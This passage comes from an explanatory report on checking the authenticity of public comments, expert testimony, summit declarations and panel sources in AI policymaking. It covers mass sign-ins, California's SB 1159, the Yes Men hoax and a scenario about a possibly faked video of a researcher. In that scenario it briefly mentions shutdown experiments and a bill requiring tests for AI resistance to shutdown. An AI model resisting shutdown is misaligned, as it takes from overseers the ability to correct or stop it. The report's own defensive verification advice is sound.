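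A security blogger's analysis, *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (Unmitigated Risk, 2026), covered all 123,289 sign-ins recorded by 23 February and found odd patterns on both sides. After the blogger removed every name that appeared only overnight, about 90,400 remained against the tax and 9,100 in favor.

Some of the tests are weak. The blogger finds it suspicious that most overnight names never appeared during the day, but someone who signs in only once, at midnight, wouldn't appear during the day either. A forger with a good mailing list could also pass every test, because a unique name isn't a verified person. But these problems don't change the main point, which is that removing the known duplicates would still leave far more sign-ins against the tax than for it. The total was unreliable, but the opposition on the website was probably large.

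The legislature's form had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. According to the blogger, some services pay people to solve these puzzles and charge $1 to $3 per thousand submissions. At those prices, 37,824 false sign-ins would cost between $38 and $113.

A better defence is to email each person a link and count only those who click it. This would have stopped whoever typed Hunt's name with a made-up email address, but not someone who opened thousands of email accounts. It would also exclude some real people, since organisers of open letters have found that signers overlook confirmation messages. Planners quoted by Planning Magazine suggest asking for a ZIP code, which is less intrusive but much weaker, because campaign mailing lists usually include postal addresses.

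Officials could also stop treating the total number of sign-ins as a measure of public opinion. People who sign in are volunteers, so even an accurate count can't show what everyone else thinks. Invest in Washington Now says that several polls found more than 60% support for the tax that lost by ten to one on the website. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would be more informative than either side's sign-ins. Committees would then read the comments for their content and verify any attributed to an expert.

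### California's SB 1159

California Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026 and cited the 20,000 emails as a reason. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It should take effect in January 2027, like most California laws passed this year.

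The Act specifies that AI systems and robots do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under seven state laws that grant rights relating to public records, open meetings, rule-making and the environment. It also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to create the false impression that a human being has addressed a government agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. This prohibition would apply if someone used a clone of Halloran's voice to address a county board.

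The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) sets out why two groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy objected that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and could decide accurately only by intruding on people's privacy. California's open-meetings law for local government lets people comment under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient person's request by declaring them to be an AI. Both groups thought agencies already had enough power to deal with excessive records requests.

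The legislature addressed part of this with an amendment that allows people to use AI, including assistive technology, for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. The amendment protects a disabled resident who dictates a comment to a chatbot, but it may not protect a researcher who uses AI to send the same records request to 400 cities, a case close to the First Amendment Coalition's example.

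The Act is also poorly suited to the case that prompted it. It lets agencies use the free detection tools that California's AI Transparency Act requires, but those tools cover images, video and sound, and the air district received emails. The ban on false representation covers only AI, so it wouldn't apply to a person who typed Hunt's name into a form. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban wouldn't apply to CiviClick's campaign either. A ban on knowingly submitting a statement in someone else's name without permission, by any method, would have been simpler and broader.

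### Summits

The international AI summits have no permanent secretariat or standing rules. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since 2023, and each decided who could attend, who would speak and how to publish the results. Ministers and heads of government register through diplomatic channels, and guards check badges at the door. An impostor is therefore unlikely to reach the podium, though accredited speakers can still make false statements.

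At the exhibition alongside the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a professor from Galgotias University told India's state broadcaster that the university had developed the robot dog on its stand. Viewers recognised it as a model sold by the Chinese company Unitree, and the organisers told the university to leave. The professor was real and the video was genuine, so checking the speaker's identity or the footage would not have exposed the false claim.

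Recorded messages are easier to fake than a speech given in person. King Charles addressed the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, by recorded video. If someone who claims to work for a famous scientist sends a host such a recording, staff can call the scientist's office on a published number and play the version they intend to show. They need to check the final version because an editor may have shortened it after the speaker approved it. This takes one phone call per recording and requires an earlier deadline for speakers.

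The most likely failure is a false communiqué or list of signatories, which anyone can make with a word processor. During the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, activists called the Yes Men published a fake press release from Canada's environment ministry on a website with a plausible address. It promised to cut emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. Within hours, the prime minister's spokesman had blamed a well-known environmental campaigner who had nothing to do with it.

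AI summits are also vulnerable to forgery when a declaration is announced before its text is published. In New Delhi, India's technology minister announced broad agreement on a declaration on 20 February, but the text came out the next day, with 88 countries and international organisations listed. In between, anyone could have circulated a convincing fake. A well-informed reader might also have doubted the genuine document, because it listed the United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's statement in Paris.

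A summit host can reduce the risk of a forged joint statement by announcing in advance the one web address where the statement will appear, and by publishing a hash with it. Each signatory can then post the same text on its own government's site. A journalist could compare two copies in a minute, and a forger would have to break into several governments' websites to make the copies match. Some governments will need a day or two to post their copy, so a missing copy on the first evening does not prove that the statement is fake.

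Summits usually don't publish a full transcript, which makes it harder to check a quotation from a panel discussion. Hosts could keep the complete video online and add a searchable automatic transcript, with a warning to check quotations against the audio. Correcting the transcript by hand for a week of parallel sessions would be expensive, so a sensible compromise would be to correct only the main speeches.

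### Scientific panels

Scientific panels work for months or years and publish their authors' names, so a false author would have to deceive colleagues over dozens of meetings. False sources and impostors who email authors are greater risks.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the newest of the scientific panels. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's main product is a yearly summary of existing research, meant to inform policy but not to recommend specific policies.

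Each UN document carries a symbol, such as A/RES/79/325 for the resolution that created the panel, which anyone can look up in the UN's online document system. An aide who suspects that a "leaked" resolution is forged can find the official text in a couple of minutes and compare the two. An unpublished panel draft has no official copy to compare it with, so the aide has to ask the panel's secretariat whether it is authentic.

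Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts, but the writers make the final decisions on content. The 2025 edition put an asterisk beside references that came from AI companies and preprints with at least half of their authors working for one. The asterisks help readers look for bias, but someone still has to check that each reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

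The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-documented process. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientists choose among them. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Separate review editors check that authors have dealt with the comments. The IPCC eventually publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Governments approve the summary for policy-makers line by line, so the official wording is settled before anyone can misquote it.

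The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew 78,007 review comments. Reviewers register themselves and declare their own expertise, so a stranger could sign up as Halloran. That matters less than it would in Washington State, because authors don't count comments as votes. If an impostor points out an error in a graph, the authors can check the graph and correct it, but if the comment reports unpublished results, they need to know whether Halloran really wrote it. The IPCC could cheaply send every reviewer a list of the comments filed in their name, using an address from a university's website where one exists.

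Careful review doesn't catch every bad source. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The claim was badly wrong even though every document in the chain was genuine. The IPCC expressed regret in 2010 and then adopted a formal procedure for handling possible errors. Its rules also make authors responsible for the quality of sources outside scientific journals.

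Opening each of the more than 14,000 sources cited in the 2021 report would take about 1,170 hours at five minutes per source, or only five hours for each of its 234 authors. Checking that a source exists and says roughly what the sentence claims would catch a chatbot's invented references. It would have missed the glacier error, because the WWF report did contain the date. For the few findings that legislators are likely to quote, a second person should trace the claim back to the original data.

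### A video two days before a vote

Suppose Halloran has become famous for her shutdown experiments and has testified in favor of a bill that would require AI companies to test for resistance to shutdown. A US House committee will vote on the bill at four on Thursday. At four on Tuesday, the staff receive a two-minute video from an address none of them recognises. In it, Halloran says that she was wrong, the tests are worthless and members should reject the bill. The clip is already spreading on X.

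The clerk first saves the original message and file, computes the file's hash, and records when they arrived and from whom. The clerk asks the sender for the earliest copy and asks how they got it. The chair and the senior minority member then receive the same short note saying that the committee has a video, that nobody has confirmed it, and that members should not quote it. Telling both prevents one party from using the clip before the other knows about it.

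Software can check for a watermark or a C2PA record in a few minutes. A valid record from Halloran's university would help, but the clerk could conclude almost nothing from finding neither.

The clerk next calls Halloran on the number in the file from her earlier testimony. The clerk should ask whether she said these words, when and where she said them, whether anybody has cut or rearranged them, and whether they are her view today. Asking only "Is this video real?" is too vague, since she may have recorded just part of it. If the clip comes from a lecture in which she was describing her critics' position, she could truthfully answer that she said the words but doesn't hold that view.

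The expert's university press office can help the clerk reach her, but it can't confirm on her behalf whether a video of her is genuine. A press officer who doesn't know she has changed her mind may sincerely call a genuine video fake. An assistant may call it fake to protect her from controversy. If she is on a plane until Wednesday morning, the clerk can leave a message and try a co-author who knows where she is.

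If Halloran confirms the video, the committee still has to decide whether her statement is a good reason to reject the bill. Members will want to know what changed, such as whether a new experiment failed or she found a mistake in an old one, and whether she has taken money from a company that opposes the bill. A scientist can change her mind for excellent reasons, but a two-minute clip gives members little chance to judge them.

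A new hearing would be hard to arrange. House rules require a week's notice unless the committee votes to waive it or the chair and the senior minority member agree there is good cause. Testimony by video would also need the Majority Leader's written approval. But a committee may accept a short, sworn written statement. Halloran could send one on Wednesday, after staff from both parties have questioned her together on a video call and recorded her answers. The clerk would give her a passphrase by phone beforehand.

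The committee then publishes Halloran's statement, the staff's questions and her answers on its website, with the original video and its hash. The committee also notes there that staff reached her through contact details they already had. Anyone who sees a shortened clip can compare it with the published copy. Halloran should read the transcript before publication to correct any transcription errors, but the committee should mark any change in substance as an addition.

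If she denies making the video, the committee should treat it as false unless the sender produces specific evidence against her denial, such as the original recording backed by witnesses who were in the room. Her word isn't conclusive, since people do disown embarrassing statements. But she has testified under her own name and her account can be tested, while an unknown sender who stops answering emails has offered nothing to support the video.

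The correction should go to every member who received the first note, and to anyone the clerk knows has repeated the claim. Because many viewers still rely on a video they know is fake, the notice should restate what Halloran found and link to her testimony. Staff should also search their briefing papers for the claim, keep the file for investigators, and report the posts to X.

The hardest case is when nobody can reach Halloran by Thursday afternoon. The better default is to vote on the confirmed evidence and leave the clip out of the record, because if committees always postponed the vote, anyone could delay a bill with a two-minute fake. If the clip turns out to be genuine, Halloran can make her case before the whole House votes. A committee might reasonably postpone when its decision can't be reversed and a short delay would do little harm.

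If the committee learns of the forgery only after the vote, the chair should announce the forgery publicly and add a note to the record beside any speech that relied on the video. Members who changed their vote because of the video can say so and ask the committee to reconsider, if its rules still allow that. The staff work in this example would take perhaps a day, mostly on the interview and the official copy. Preserving the file and making the first calls would take less than an hour.

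### Minimum and stronger measures

The minimum measures below need no new technology, and a small staff could adopt them now. The stronger ones make sense when a statement could decide an important vote or finding.

| Situation | Minimum | Objection | Stronger | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness at a hearing | Call the witness through contact details found independently. | A new researcher may have no public number. | Hear the witness in person, or use a passphrase for video. | Travel excludes some people, and a passphrase can leak. |
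| Written evidence | Confirm it with the author before quoting it. | A forgery that nobody quotes can still influence staff. | Confirm every submission and have authors check the published copy. | Staff may wait weeks for replies. |
| Mass comments | Never report a total without explaining how many senders confirmed. | Officials will notice the volume anyway. | Count only people who click an emailed link. | Some real people will miss the email. |
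| Late video | Keep it out of the record until the speaker confirms it. | A genuine change of mind may come too late. | Obtain a sworn statement and question the speaker live. | Few experts can be available at a day's notice. |
| Summit declaration | Announce the official web address in advance. | Hackers could break into the site. | Publish a signed file and a copy on each signatory's site. | Some governments will be slow to post it. |
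| Panel report | Have an author open every source. | A real source can still be wrong. | Trace the main findings to the original data and publish review comments. | This takes time, and reviewers may be less frank. |
| Protected source | One trusted staff member confirms the person's identity privately. | The public has to trust that staff member. | Staff from both parties confirm it and look for independent documents. | Each extra person could reveal the name. |

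Protected sources need an exemption from publication and from any rule that requires a provenance record, but staff should still check them, because a forger could also ask for anonymity. An engineer who reports a skipped safety test can show a staff member proof of employment over a private channel. Staff should not send a confirmation message to the engineer's work address, where the employer might read it. The committee can then publish that it has confirmed the person's job, as long as enough people hold that job that the description doesn't identify the engineer.

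British committees can accept evidence anonymously or confidentially. They publish anonymous evidence without the author's name, and the author has to remove identifying details from the text and the file's metadata. Committee members read confidential evidence but do not publish it. UK Parliament warns that anonymity is not failsafe and recommends confidentiality to anyone worried about being identified. The committee has the final say on either request, so the engineer should ask what it will agree to before sending the video.
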